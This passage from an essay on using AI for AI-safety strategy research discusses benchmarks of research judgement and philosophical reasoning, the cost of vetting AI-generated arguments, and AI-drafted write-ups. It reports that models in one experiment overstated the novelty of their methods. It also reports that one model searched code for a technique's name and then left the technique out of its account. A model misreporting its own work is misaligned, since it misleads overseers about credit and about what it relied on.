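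*IdeaTaste* is also a poor guide to strategy because it measures agreement with what a research community did next. An agent that found an important idea everyone else had overlooked would score worse than one that predicted the next fashionable topic, even though the overlooked idea is what a funder of strategic research is paying for.

Epoch's design would work better for testing strategic insight. Researchers could take a model whose training data ends before November 2025, ask it how people should choose between safety problems, and see whether it produces Dai's argument. It might succeed only because its training data included Critch's 2020 post, but recalling a forgotten argument when it is needed would also be useful.

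### Judgement

An AI that produces hundreds of arguments saves little work if people cannot tell which ones are right. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for experiments on AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

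Before the discussions, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one researcher felt confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time.

Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time. The other models did no better than guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points in either direction, so the test can't rank the models reliably.

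Part of the gap may be easy to close. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18, models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. The models also couldn't discuss their choices with anyone, and discussion had helped the researchers.

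The low agreement between researchers is a bigger problem for strategy than the models' scores. In 23% of disagreements, the researchers made different predictions about things like how well a technique would work or how future AI would behave. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Strategists disagree about the same things and usually can't run an experiment to see who is right. In 9% of cases, one researcher did not know about relevant earlier work, as happened with Dai and Critch.

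Cooper and colleagues try to avoid such disagreements by having people rate arguments instead of conclusions. People who disagree about a moral theory may still agree that a particular objection to it is important or misses the point. One of their examples is an argument meant to derive a moral duty from plain facts. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

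One objection to this argument is that its first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated the strength of this objection 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. The moral claim is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Claude Opus 4 rated the objection 0.9, despite identifying that the first premise describes a belief.

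Models have improved since then. By 2026 the dataset held 1,461 objections to 560 positions on subjects including AI risk, and it is probably the closest thing to a test of strategic reasoning. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combined it with tests of logical consistency and decision theory in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6, where 0 is guessing and about 91 is the highest score they think possible given the noise in human ratings. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and models may come close to the limit on the dataset of objections in the second half of 2027.

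Opus 5 nevertheless scored near chance on the test of research proposals. Recognising a bad objection may be a different skill from recognising a good project, or the test's 92 pairs may be too few to detect the model's skill.

Both tests also treat the experts' opinion as the right answer, and Emery Cooper alone rated nearly all the objections. A model with a perfect score would share the experts' blind spots, but a crucial consideration may be something they have missed or would at first reject. Cooper and colleagues warn that safety training could make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, which they call an essential philosophical skill.

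### The cost of sorting through cheap ideas

An invented example shows how much depends on judgement. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 strategic arguments at almost no cost, and exactly one contains a new insight. Expert readers spend an hour on each argument, keeping a good one 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. Each new reader sees only what the previous reader kept.

| Readers so far | Hours spent | Bad arguments left | Chance that the insight is still there |
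|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 80% |
| 2 | 1,200 | 40 | 64% |
| 3 | 1,240 | 8 | 51% |

Three readers together spend about 0.6 researcher-years and have an even chance of keeping the insight, so each insight that survives takes about 1.2 researcher-years. In the earlier invented example, a new idea took six researcher-years once the easy ones had been found, so the AI cuts the time needed to about a fifth. But if only one argument in 10,000 is a real insight, each insight takes about 12 researcher-years of reading, and people would find insights faster without the AI. Nobody seems to have measured how many of the arguments are real insights.

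The eight bad arguments that survive could also do harm if someone acts on them. The example assumes that the readers make unrelated mistakes. If they share the same assumptions, the second and third readers will approve whatever the first one approved, and 200 bad arguments will get through.

### Exposition

Writing up known arguments avoids much of this difficulty, because the person who made the argument can check the draft. In 2013 MIRI could not find enough people who could interview Yudkowsky or Shulman and write something good from their notes. AI can now do parts of that job. Baig and colleagues recorded and transcribed their researchers' discussions, then used language models to sort the disagreements by cause. A strategy group could likewise record its meetings and have a model draft a page on each argument for the speakers to correct.

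AI agents have also written up research in bulk. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods and wrote a short paper about each one before testing it. Each paper had to include the method's motivation, at least five references and enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. Another AI rejected any paper that did not match the code. A strategic argument has no code to compare it with, so the speaker would have to check it.

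Neither group was trying to record insiders' strategic views, so how much time a model could save is a guess. MIRI's short posts took up to 25 hours each. If a model did most of the writing and an expert spent two hours talking and correcting, 100 posts would take 200 hours of expert time instead of as many as 2,500. Writing time would then no longer be a good reason to leave these views unpublished. Using a model would not help with arguments that people keep private because they fear for their reputations or think the ideas are dangerous.

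AI-written accounts may also make it harder to find out who had an idea first. Owen and Bye found that both models in Epoch's experiment exaggerated the novelty of their methods and barely mentioned earlier work, even when their reasoning showed they had relied on it. GPT-6 Astra, a later model that had probably seen the original paper in training, searched the code for the technique's name and then left the technique out of its account.

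AI can help find earlier work when people ask it to. Chen and colleagues had four agents survey the literature before the other agents began. In a single run on sycophancy without this step, the agents closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29% with it. A similar survey in 2025 might have found Critch's post for Dai.

### Leaving the questions to later AI systems

If AI will soon be much better at finding strategic insights, people could leave the abstract questions until then. Cooper and colleagues say a core hope is that AI will help people understand their situation and plan for what is coming. They think that once models can do such work as well as human experts, the models' output might far exceed what people produce without them. In that case, a researcher who spends six years on a question now may be doing work that AI could do in an afternoon a few years later.

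Cooper and colleagues want developers to improve these particular skills early, so that good advice comes before the most dangerous abilities. If people simply wait, the advice may come later, because companies train models mostly on tasks where they can get plenty of reliable feedback. Chen and colleagues similarly worry that AI systems may improve one another's abilities faster than their alignment.

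Dai doubts that AI advisers will be good enough at philosophy, because it is hard to teach an AI philosophy when nobody knows how to judge its answers. Rising scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index are some evidence against this view, since models have learned to rate philosophical objections more like experts do. However, Dai is concerned with questions on which the experts themselves may be confused, and a model that agrees with them is not much help on those questions.

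People will also need some answers before better AI advisers exist. Dai's argument about legible problems is useful while companies are deciding what to release and researchers are choosing what to work on. It would be much less useful afterwards, even if an AI could rediscover it quickly. People must decide how far to trust an AI's strategic advice before they rely on it, and they can't settle that by asking the same AI.

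Other questions can wait more safely. For example, people could leave most questions about governing distant space to the Long Reflection, if there is one. A funder could therefore pay for work on questions that affect decisions in the next few years and leave many of the rest to later AI systems. Sorting the questions is difficult, because a philosophical question that looks remote, such as what makes a life go well, may affect what developers train their models to value now.
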